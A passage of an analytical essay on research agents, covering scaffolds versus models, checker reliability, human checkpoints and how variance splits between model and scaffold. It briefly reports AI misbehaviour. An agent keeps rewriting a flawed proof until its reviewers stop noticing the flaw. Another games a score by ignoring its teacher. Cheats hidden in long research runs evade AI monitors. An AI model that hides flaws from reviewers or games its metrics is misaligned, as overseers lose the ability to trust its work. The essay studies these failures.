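If $p = 0.05$ and a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right only 32 per cent of the time. If the checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers instead, that rises to 83 per cent. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more attempts cannot make up for a checker that accepts too many wrong answers.

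Good checkers are common in programming, where tests can run the code, and in some areas of mathematics. For a literature review or a research plan, the checker is usually another call to a language model. In the AI co-mathematician, several AI reviewers must all approve a report before the agent can mark it as finished. Zheng and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. In some runs, which they call relatively rare, an agent that cannot repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. In others, the agent and its reviewers never agree, and the argument becomes more hallucinated with every round.

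A program that shows users only approved answers can hide useful ideas in drafts it correctly rejected. When the mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question in group theory, a reviewer agent found a gap in the system's proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft anyway, saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it and knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof.

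### One model in several scaffolds

These mechanisms work together in a finished agent, so some researchers compare whole scaffolds. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the results of five leading open-source coding agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. An agent solves an issue if the project's tests pass. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five.

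Hao and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold failed to solve 37 solvable issues, and that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the scaffold. The spread between the agents supports this conclusion, because the best scaffold solved at least 28 more issues than any other with the same weights, and luck is an unlikely explanation for so large a lead. The 37 missed issues are weaker evidence, because the comparison does not account for chance. A scaffold with an 80 per cent chance of solving each of the 184 issues would solve about 147 in one run and miss about 37, but five runs would together solve practically all 184. Another attempt with the same scaffold might therefore solve some of the 37 without a new design.

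The rest of the ReCreate study tests whether software can improve a scaffold automatically. GPT-5 mini does the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the records of GPT-5 mini's successes and failures on about twenty practice tasks, then edits the scaffold's prompts, tools and stored advice. GPT-5 mini averaged 66.15 across thirteen sets of new tasks with the edited scaffolds, against 60.05 with the best of three human designs. The gain over a plain instruction to reason step by step varied widely. It was less than two points on issues from the web framework Django and fifteen on tasks with the numerical library NumPy.

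Some of the edits are almost trivial. Coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty, and adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2 per cent. In data science tasks, agents often tested a statistical model on the data it was trained on. GPT-5 mini can test on separate data, but it does so reliably only when the scaffold requires it.

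The gains depended on which model edited the scaffold. When GPT-5 mini edited its own, the result did not beat the human designs in most fields. So although the model doing the work stayed fixed, a stronger model's knowledge entered through the prompts and tools. Human builders also add knowledge this way when they write down what an expert would check. What a scaffold adds therefore includes what its author knew, and a company that uses a frontier model to write its scaffolds depends on that model both for the scaffold and for the work done inside it.

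This kind of scaffold also suits the builders' case better than delegation does. SearchSwarm's instructions for writing a brief are not specific to any subject, so they would help a chemist and an AI researcher equally, whereas the advice ReCreate distils from failures in Django is mostly about Django. The average scores do not show how much of that advice would help elsewhere, but for a builder who wants a differential tool, subject-specific expertise is more promising than better general control loops.

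### The AI co-mathematician's 48 per cent

The largest reported gain in mathematics comes from the AI co-mathematician, which Zheng and colleagues built without training a new model. A coordinating agent agrees on the research question with the user and hands parts of it to parallel workstreams. Each workstream can search the literature, write and run programs, or request a proof. Some steps have hard rules. For example, a coding agent cannot declare its program finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts them.

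Epoch tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. For this test the system worked without human help and returned a single answer. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent), including three that no earlier system had solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model underneath most of its agents, had scored 19 per cent. Epoch entered the problems itself and the developers could not see them, so they could not have tuned the scaffold to the test.

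The design of the workflow does not account for all 29 points. Epoch's usual tests cap the number of tokens a model may use, while the AI co-mathematician had no such cap and could take up to 48 hours per problem. It also used its own tools instead of Epoch's, whose Python tool stops after 30 seconds. The model was not quite fixed either, because the proof-writing agent could call Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that uses more computation for reasoning.

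If Gemini had the same 19 per cent chance of solving every problem, extra computation alone could raise its score to about 47 per cent, given three independent attempts and a perfect checker. But the problems vary widely in difficulty and no perfect checker exists, so three plain attempts would probably score well below that. The system also beat a single call to Deep Think on Google's internal set of 100 research problems, which suggests that access to Deep Think does not fully explain its advantage. Giving Gemini alone the same budget would settle how much the workflow added, but Zheng and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

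Both scores are from the original version of the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced corrections to errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's results page for the model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, lists a score of 27 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, which is not comparable with the older 48 per cent. The page also lists 100 per cent as the best score so far, so newer systems have since passed the level that the scaffold reached in May.

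### What it means for a model to have a capability

Critics of scaffolding often say that it can only elicit abilities the model already has. Research, they argue, depends on skills that papers seldom describe, such as thinking of a hypothesis worth testing or seeing what an odd result means, so retrieval cannot supply them. A control loop that asks a model that is poor at research for ideas fifty times will collect fifty poor ideas, so on this view only a better model would help.

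Step-by-step reasoning and tools enlarge what a model can compute without changing its weights. A typical language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If it must say immediately where a ball ends up after someone has swapped three cups a thousand times, it has to follow all thousand swaps within that fixed amount. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step is easy, and the model can solve problems that it could not solve in one step. Tools extend this further. In a problem about geometric tilings, the AI co-mathematician translated the question into a form that a standard logic-solving program could handle, and the program found the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think tried to reason their way to it, which was much harder.

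Critics can accept all this and still keep their conclusion. Current models already reason step by step, so that gain is part of the baseline and a scaffold can't add it again. Documents and tools supply work that other people have done. In the extreme case, if a prompt contained the full solution to a research problem, nobody would credit the model for repeating it.

Taken literally, though, the critics' claim is false. A scaffold that includes a chess program will play excellent chess with any model that can pass the moves along. The claim is reasonable if it is limited to affordable scaffolds that do not contain the hard part of the answer. Whether it holds then depends on what people mean by a capability being "present". Critics usually mean that the model produces the essential idea by itself with a fair probability, while builders mean that some affordable scaffold makes the whole system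 succeed reliably.

One of the two meanings can apply when the other does not apply at all. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step task right 70 per cent of the time, it will finish the task in about 0.08 per cent of attempts ($0.7^{20}$), so the capability looks absent. Fifty complete attempts, or a thousand steps of work, raise the chance of at least one success only to about 4 per cent. If a reliable checker examines every step and the model gets up to three tries at each, the chance of passing a step rises to 97.3 per cent and the chance of finishing to about 58 per cent, for at most sixty steps of work. The critics are describing tasks with a step that needs an insight the model rarely has. If the model has that insight only 0.05 per cent of the time, the chance of finishing falls back to about 0.09 per cent, even with the checker and three tries.

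Discussions of training use "elicitation" in another sense. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, proposes that post-training mostly strengthens behaviour that was already latent after pretraining. On this view, a model can have a capability it never displays, as Tongyi DeepResearch perhaps did with delegation before Lan and colleagues trained it. Much of the progress of reasoning models would then also count as elicitation, so scaffolds that "only elicit" could still have large effects.

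So the practical disagreement is about how much research consists of steps that a model often gets right and that something can check. Optimists about scaffolds think that most research combines existing ideas, often from fields whose specialists don't read each other, and that an agent has an advantage because it can search all those fields. They add that experiments can check the steps where they are quick and cheap to run. The AI co-mathematician gives this view some support. In Lackenby's case, the method that led to the proof came from one of the AI reviewers while it was criticising a different argument. The idea was Gemini's in the critics' sense, but it came up only because the scaffold had arranged for a second reading.

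The same reasoning is a problem for anyone building a differential tool. If scaffolds help most where checking is quick and easy, they should help a great deal with making a training program faster or raising a model's test score, and much less with deciding whether a safety argument is sound.

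## What human checkpoints add and what they hold back

Some builders of differential tools rely on human checkpoints to keep the tools differential. They argue that if the iron agent has to wait for a physician to approve its criteria, it remains a physician's assistant and cannot become a system that does every kind of research by itself. Ought had a similar idea when it wanted steps that people endorse. Whether this approach works depends on what the person does at the checkpoint.

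A person at a checkpoint can do three things. They can choose the question, as the physician does when ruling out studies of pregnant women. They can correct errors, such as the model dropping a trial because it misread the dose. They can also approve actions before the program takes them, such as running code or sending patient records to another server.

*MatHarness* (2026), a paper about a research agent for materials science, sorts human interventions by type. Most of its categories concern the research question or the correctness of the work, such as changing the goal, supplying missing scientific information or ruling out a method. In its case study, people handled more mundane matters, such as deciding which hardware should run which calculations, restricting which running programs the agent could shut down, and fixing a fault that trapped it in a loop when it resumed from a saved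 state.

### What reviews add to a chain of steps

Error correction is the easiest job to quantify. McAteer's agent, with 95 per cent reliability at each step, finished a twenty-step task about 36 per cent of the time. If a person reviewed the work after every five steps and repaired 80 per cent of the blocks that contained an error, that rate would rise to about 83 per cent. The agent gets a five-step block right without help with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, and repairs raise the share of correct blocks to about 95.5 per cent. The task has four blocks, so the probability that all of them are correct is $0.955^4 \approx 0.83$.

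In general, if $p$ is the reliability of a step, $n$ the number of steps, $k$ the number of steps between reviews and $r$ the share of failed blocks that the reviewer repairs, the chance of success is

$$\left[1-(1-r)(1-p^k)\right]^{n/k}$$

To reach 83 per cent without reviews, the model would have to cut its errors from 5 per cent of steps to about 0.9 per cent. The checkpoint therefore adds capability as well as oversight, though it adds less capability as the model becomes more reliable.

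| Reliability per step | Success without reviews | Success with four reviews | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 71% | 59 |
| 95% | 36% | 83% | 47 |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.6% | 2 |

The table keeps the task the same length, but people tend to give better models longer tasks. At 99 per cent reliability per step, a hundred-step task succeeds 37 per cent of the time without reviews and 82 per cent of the time with a review every five steps. The gain from reviews is almost the same as on the shorter task at 95 per cent.

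The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that repairs are perfect, so the next block starts from correct work. If the model misunderstood the question at the start, every block will contain the same mistake, and a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it again. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never spoil good work. If they spoil one good block in twenty, the success rate falls from 83 to 70 per cent.

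Tests of agents usually leave out human feedback. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) warns that these tests may therefore underestimate how useful agents are, and cites an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from zero to over 86 per cent.

### Choosing the question

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Very little of what OpenAI's coding agents write is high-level planning.

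This is a counterexample to the idea that human direction keeps a research tool from advancing general capabilities. The people directing these agents want to build better models, and the agents help them do it. When someone chooses the question at a checkpoint, the tool serves that person's aims, whether they are a physician asking about patients or an engineer at a frontier laboratory asking about training.

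Choosing a subject may also contribute less to the result than explaining how to study it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent used Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model and revised each benchmark over ten rounds. In one run it chose everything itself. In others, a person gave the aim in one sentence, or wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. The benchmarks were meant to be hard for current models, so low scores were a good result as long as AI judges found the tasks valid.

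For one benchmark, models had to decide whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer had resolved the reviewer's criticism. Muse Spark scored 90 on the benchmark that the agent designed alone and not much lower, 84.4, on the peer-review benchmark designed with the one-sentence aim. It scored 43.5 on the version designed with the detailed specification. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, scored 98.0, 83.1 and 65.9 respectively.

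On another benchmark, which covers faults in training code that cause no error message, the agent stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the run as two separate copies and gave the agent in one copy three instructions on how to build the tasks. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the final version built with those instructions and 88.1 on the version built without them.

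Each of these results comes from a single run with ten tasks, and the detailed condition combined instructions with hand-picked sources. But the gaps are large, and they suggest that the agent benefited from the person's knowledge of how to build a good test. In this case, the person's involvement also made the agent more useful for advancing general AI capabilities, because developers use hard benchmarks as targets for their next models.

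Such direction does not have to take much time. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists the human interventions in a project where an agent designed neural networks. People wrote the initial brief, told the agent to try structural changes when its results stopped improving, and required it to read its whole research log at the start of each session. The agent picked the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results.

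### Correcting the work

OpenAI also found that, over six months, its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier estimated the length of the tasks and judged whether they had succeeded. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering. The figure is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how many of these tasks would have failed without intervention.

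In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left agents to correct their own work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and rented processors for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

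The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. People intervened three times during the runs, but never on the science. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable writing.

The agents had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the reliability formula's terms, the reviews found the failures but $r$ was close to zero. One agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. A researcher who checked on it that evening might have told it to keep exploring, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test this.

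Their evidence is thin in other ways. They studied only two questions, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But most of the same failures appeared when they gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold.

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) was an early comparison of one agent with and without human feedback. In the version with feedback, a person could review the work after each phase and send it back with notes. Outside reviewers gave the resulting papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, against 3.8 for papers the agent wrote alone. Scores for technical quality rose, but scores for significance and contribution hardly changed. The people giving feedback found it difficult to make the agents follow their vision.

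*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics. The quality scores below are averages over the runs that produced a valid paper. The last column counts all other runs as failures.

| When a person stepped in | Mean quality (1–10) | Accepted papers, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.03 | 2 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 5.03 | 5 |
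| At six important decisions | 7.27 | 7 |
| At the end of every phase | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every stage | 5.19 | 5 |
| Only before the experiment | 4.28 | 3 |
| Only after the experiment | 5.08 | 3 |

A few well-placed interventions did better than approval at every stage. Liu and colleagues think approvals at unimportant stages add noise. With only ten topics, the difference between seven accepted papers and five could easily be luck, although the gap in mean quality is harder to attribute to chance. The paper gives two counts of interventions for the best setting, 6 in a table and 19 in the text, so it is unclear how much human effort the gain required.

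A person can catch problems that an automatic check misses. On one topic, the agent was comparing ways to test statistical models on small samples. When it worked alone, all eight methods showed exactly zero bias. An automatic check accepted the zeros because they matched the experiment's records, but it couldn't tell whether they answered the research question. In the guided run, a person asked whether the methods produced different outcomes at all, and the agent produced a usable comparison.

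Human guidance added less in a test that scored only the experiments and their analysis. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model throughout, the older scaffold AI Scientist v2 scored 0.419, while AutoResearchClaw scored 0.596 alone and 0.648 with human guidance. The better scaffold therefore raised the score about three times as much as the guidance did. *PaperClaw* (2026) also reports a limited benefit. A guided run and an autonomous run of its agent, on different topics, both scored 7.0 out of 10, while an autonomous run that stalled before measuring anything scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* concludes that human steering mainly rescues the weakest runs.

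Dictating an agent's steps can make its work worse. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. People chose the problem and the score. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents reached 97 per cent after five more days. The agents made much less progress when Anthropic required them to work in a fixed order, from ideas to a plan to code.

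Humans still needed to inspect the agents' work. One agent ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each problem, so the researchers disqualified the entry. The best method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

This kind of inspection becomes harder as runs get longer. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of AI research runs that contained cheating, most of which the researchers had inserted themselves. The median record contained 264 commands and over a million characters, and only one command was a cheat. The best AI monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. A person who reads only the agent's final report would have little chance of finding the cheat, so a repair rate of 80 per cent may be far too high for long runs.

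### Approving actions

Approval has the least bearing on whether a tool is differential. Requiring a person's permission before an agent deletes a file protects the file equally well whether the agent is reviewing iron trials or training a language model. But the best evidence on how attentive people are at checkpoints comes from approvals.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic engineering post gave the figure as 93 per cent. A high approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. To find out whether people read them, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, with the rate falling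 from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect if repeated approval becomes a habit. If reviewers repaired only 13.6 per cent of failed blocks in the twenty-step task, the success rate would be 42 per cent, only slightly above the 36 per cent without reviews.

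People are more attentive when there is something to think about. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Approving a plan is more like choosing which question to pursue than granting permission, and users have far fewer plans than requests to read.

### Which checkpoints last

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring users to approve every action by default in Claude Code on most of its subscription plans, and had the classifier check actions instead. Many users had already turned off approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about business customers, describes human oversight as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that business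 customers who adopted the automatic mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though customers who chose it may already have differed from the others.

Users who stop approving actions may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent, most commonly to supply missing technical context or a correction. So they rely less on approving actions, which they do badly, and continue to interrupt when needed, which they do well. But among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks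 doubled.

A human review at the end isn't guaranteed either. *Coding Agents*, a comparison by the data site Amplifying, reports that in significant projects, 33 per cent of code changes made with Claude Code had a separate human reviewer, compared with 88 per cent for Cursor, another coding agent. These figures don't count authors who read the agent's work themselves.

Suppose each review in the twenty-step task takes fifteen minutes, including repairs. One person can then supervise eight tasks in a working day, however fast the model is, and at 95 per cent reliability between six and seven will succeed on average. Without reviews, an agent would need about nineteen attempts to produce as many successes. At 99 per cent reliability it would need nine or ten. If a program can pick out the successes, the extra attempts may well cost less than the reviewer, and the economic case for dropping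 the reviews gets stronger as models improve.

Checkpoints therefore hold a tool back by limiting its output to what people have time to check, but they do so unevenly. A company can drop the reviews most easily where a test can measure the result. The robotics company Nuro already has research agents that work overnight to raise evaluation scores and return finished code for review in the morning, according to Anthropic. A committee writing treatment guidelines has to answer for the trials it excluded, so it will probably keep a person reviewing the work even when the model rarely makes mistakes. Researchers who judge safety arguments will probably do the same. If human review ends first where work can be scored, as much of the work of improving AI models can be, checkpoints will slow safety research for longer than they slow capabilities research, the opposite of what the builder of a differential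 tool wants.

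## Experiments that vary the model and the scaffold together

An experiment with a fixed model can show that a scaffold helps, but not whether a better model would have helped more. To find out, researchers run several models in several scaffolds and estimate how much of the difference in scores to attribute to each. Some conclude that the scaffold hardly matters, others that it matters more than the model. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds they compared and how they calculated each one's share.

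### Dividing the variance

In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on AARRI-Bench, which has 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might get. The tasks include picking out a paper's real contribution, objecting to a bad instruction and setting up an experiment. Three of the models ran in all three scaffolds: Mini-SWE-Agent, which is minimal, and Claude Code and Hermes Agent, which have many more features. Scores are percentages of tasks completed.

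| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen-3.6-Plus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 62.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 58.2 |
| Hermes Agent | 64.6 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 68.3 | 56.8 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| Average | 65.0 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 |

Let $y_{ms}$ be the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$. It splits into four parts:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all nine scores, $a_m$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and $b_s$ is the scaffold's average minus $\mu$. The remainder, $c_{ms}$, is the *interaction*, which is positive when a model and a scaffold do better together than their separate averages predict. For Opus in Mini-SWE-Agent, the averages predict $60.4 + 4.6 + 1.2 \approx 66.3$. The actual score is 68.3, so the interaction is about 2 points.

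Squaring each part and summing over the nine scores gives 103.6 for the model, 21.9 for the scaffold and 12.7 for the interaction, out of 138.2. The *variance shares* are therefore 75 per cent, 16 per cent and 9 per cent. Squaring exaggerates the larger effect. The best model beats the worst by 8.0 points on average and the best scaffold beats the worst by 3.4, so the model's effect is a little over twice as large in points but nearly five times as large in variance share.

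The scores are also imprecise. A score of 60 per cent on 82 tasks has a standard error of about 5.4 points ($\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 82} \approx 0.054$), while the nine scores typically lie only about 4 points from their average. Some of this error cancels when agents are compared, because they all faced the same tasks and an unusually hard selection would lower all nine scores together. A standard significance test, using the interaction to measure noise, suggests that chance alone would produce a scaffold effect this large about one time in seven and a model effect this large about one time in eighty.

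The Hermes scores need a small correction because Wang and colleagues gave its four task categories equal weight despite their different sizes, whereas their other scores weight every task equally. Weighting tasks equally lowers the score for Opus in Hermes to 62.2, level with Opus in Claude Code, and changes the shares to 77, 15 and 8 per cent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is the main bottleneck and that a good result does not require complex scaffolding. That is a fair reading of these nine scores, but the shares depend heavily on which models are included. Without Opus, the model's share of the corrected scores falls from 77 to 49 per cent and the scaffold's doubles to 30 per cent. The scaffolds are the same, and the shares change because the two remaining models score closer together.

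Interactions can be larger than the one in AARRI-Bench. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. GPT-4o solved four fewer of the fifteen tasks in ReAct, where a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, than in a scaffold with structured tool calls. A scaffold that adds worked examples to the prompt was among the best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it widened Sonnet's lead from one task to three. With fifteen tasks and a single attempt at each, some of these differences are probably luck. But when an interaction is real, that portion of the score can't be attributed to the model or the scaffold alone, which is why Guo and colleagues treat an agent's performance as a property of the pairing.

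### Training compute as a unit of comparison

A variance share only describes the models and scaffolds in one experiment. *Compute-equivalent gain* instead compares a scaffold with training. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold. Suppose a benchmark score rises by $k$ points whenever training compute grows tenfold, and a scaffold adds $\Delta$ points. Then

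$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{\Delta/k}$$

If a tenfold increase in compute raises a benchmark score by 10 points, a scaffold that adds 10 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If the same increase in compute adds only 5 points, perhaps because the benchmark is harder to improve through training, the scaffold's gain is 100.

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure in 2023 to scaffolds and other ways of improving a model after its initial training. *Just a wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. Some of the techniques improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would. LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible sequences of actions, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase.

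These figures show that a scaffold can matter a great deal even if models explain most of the variance in a table of scores. But the measure leaves out the compute used to run the scaffold, which is large if the scaffold calls the model dozens of times per question. It also has no sensible value when a scaffold retrieves a paper that appeared after training ended, because no amount of extra training compute would have put that paper into the model. Since the gain depends on the model, a figure for a 2023 model may be wrong for its successors. Developers now get much of their improvement from post-training, so they would not usually close a gap by using "ten times the pretraining compute".

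Gundlach and colleagues more recently compared scaffolds by running cost. In the strongest cases they found, a model reached the same accuracy in a specialist scaffold as in a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that progress in AI cuts the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so the change of scaffold was equivalent to roughly two years of progress. This is little evidence about the highest accuracy a scaffold can reach, but a laboratory with a fixed budget can run a hundred times as many analyses with an agent that costs a hundredth as much.

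### Why the large comparisons disagree

Gundlach and colleagues took their data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agents' scores and costs in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. It usually runs a model in a general scaffold and in one made for the benchmark. They first predicted each score from the agent's cost and the benchmark alone, which explained about 52 per cent of the variance after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

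In other studies, the model mattered more than the scaffold. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the Exgentic study by Bandel and colleagues compared five scaffolds and five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the choice of scaffold, though the scaffold still made an important difference to any one model.

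Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found an even larger imbalance. They ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. They also quizzed the models on each domain to measure their abilities separately from their success as agents. Reasoning ability, as measured by the quizzes, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance that their statistical model explained. The type and scope of the task accounted for 30.1 per cent and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

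One reason for the disagreement is that Gundlach and colleagues control for price. Better models usually cost more, so this method attributes some of their advantage to price. Suppose that spending ten times as much generally buys 20 more points, and that a model with ten times the price of its rival scores exactly 20 points higher. After controlling for price, the better model has no advantage, even though anyone who switched to it would gain 20 points. This is the right calculation for a buyer who wants the most accuracy for the money, but it is less suitable for working out where a capability comes from.

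Controlling for price can also hide a scaffold's contribution. A scaffold that gains accuracy by making many extra calls looks ordinary for its price, while one that reaches the same accuracy with fewer calls looks excellent. The control therefore favours efficient scaffolds, and the method alone does not show how much this skews the overall comparison.

A second reason is that most scaffolds on the leaderboard are used for a single benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues add the scaffold to their prediction, the entry for a science or web-browsing specialist only has to fit scores in that specialty, whereas each model gets one entry for all the benchmarks. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at using a browser, its entry falls somewhere in between and reflects neither. The prediction therefore credits scaffolds for being good at particular things, but mostly doesn't do the same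 for models. Because scaffolds and benchmarks overlap, Gundlach and colleagues entered the benchmarks first so that easy tests would not be credited to scaffolds. That deals with differences in difficulty but not with this imbalance.

Exgentic has the opposite tendency. Bandel and colleagues ran the original scaffolds on every benchmark without adapting how they solved the tasks. A scaffold that did very well on one benchmark and poorly on another would have an unremarkable average, so a scaffold that a firm had tuned to one kind of work would look worse in such a test than it does to the firm's customers.

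The result also depends on how much the tested models and scaffolds differ. The models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested ranged from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out more than a year later. Their two scaffolds, ReAct and a loop with structured tool calls, were closely related. When the models are very different and the scaffolds are very similar, the models will account for most of the variance. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a scaffold that sends results to a reviewer or prevents the agent from finishing until it has tested its hypothesis.

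The researchers did try a more extreme form of help, inserting steps from earlier successful runs into the agent's context. One or two steps were enough to raise performance in tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as using machine learning to predict a property of a material. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which ions a solution contains, agents improved only when given almost the complete solution. This is better evidence for the critics than the 1.5 per cent figure, because it shows where good context stops helping. It is also awkward for builders of differential tools, because one or two steps helped in a machine-learning task but not in chemical analysis.

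Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed the same leaderboard as Gundlach and colleagues in a different way. They left out price, allowed both models and scaffolds to be better on some benchmarks than others, and used a larger set of results, nearly 30,000 attempts at single tasks. For average performance across benchmarks, they found about a 50 per cent probability that models vary more than scaffolds do, so the data don't show which varies more.

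The scaffolds' lead therefore depended on how Gundlach and colleagues set up their analysis, although the comparison doesn't show which of their choices produced it. Nor does it show that models and scaffolds matter equally, because the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds on each benchmark, which is too few to tell. Hardy and colleagues did find an 84 per cent probability that scaffolds have more effect than models on *which* tasks an agent solves. For example, two scaffolds could each solve half of a benchmark's tasks, but quite different halves.

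Hardy and colleagues also asked how far anyone can trust a ranking of models when scaffolds behave so differently. They measured the reliability of a ranking as

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ comes from models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ from models suiting particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ from everything else. The benchmark has $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. A value near 1 means that other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind would produce nearly the same ranking.

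Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms in the denominator toward zero but does not change $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, model rankings had a reliability of 0.148, which would rise only to 0.153 with infinitely many tasks. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose an agent even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

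On CORE-Bench Hard, a research benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code, better models apparently stayed better in whatever scaffold they ran. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the order of the models would agree between two scaffolds, and their rough figures were 0.852 for this benchmark and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web. The scaffold can still matter when the order is stable, because adding the same amount to every model's performance leaves the order unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues saw some of the largest differences between scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard.

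### The GAIA comparison

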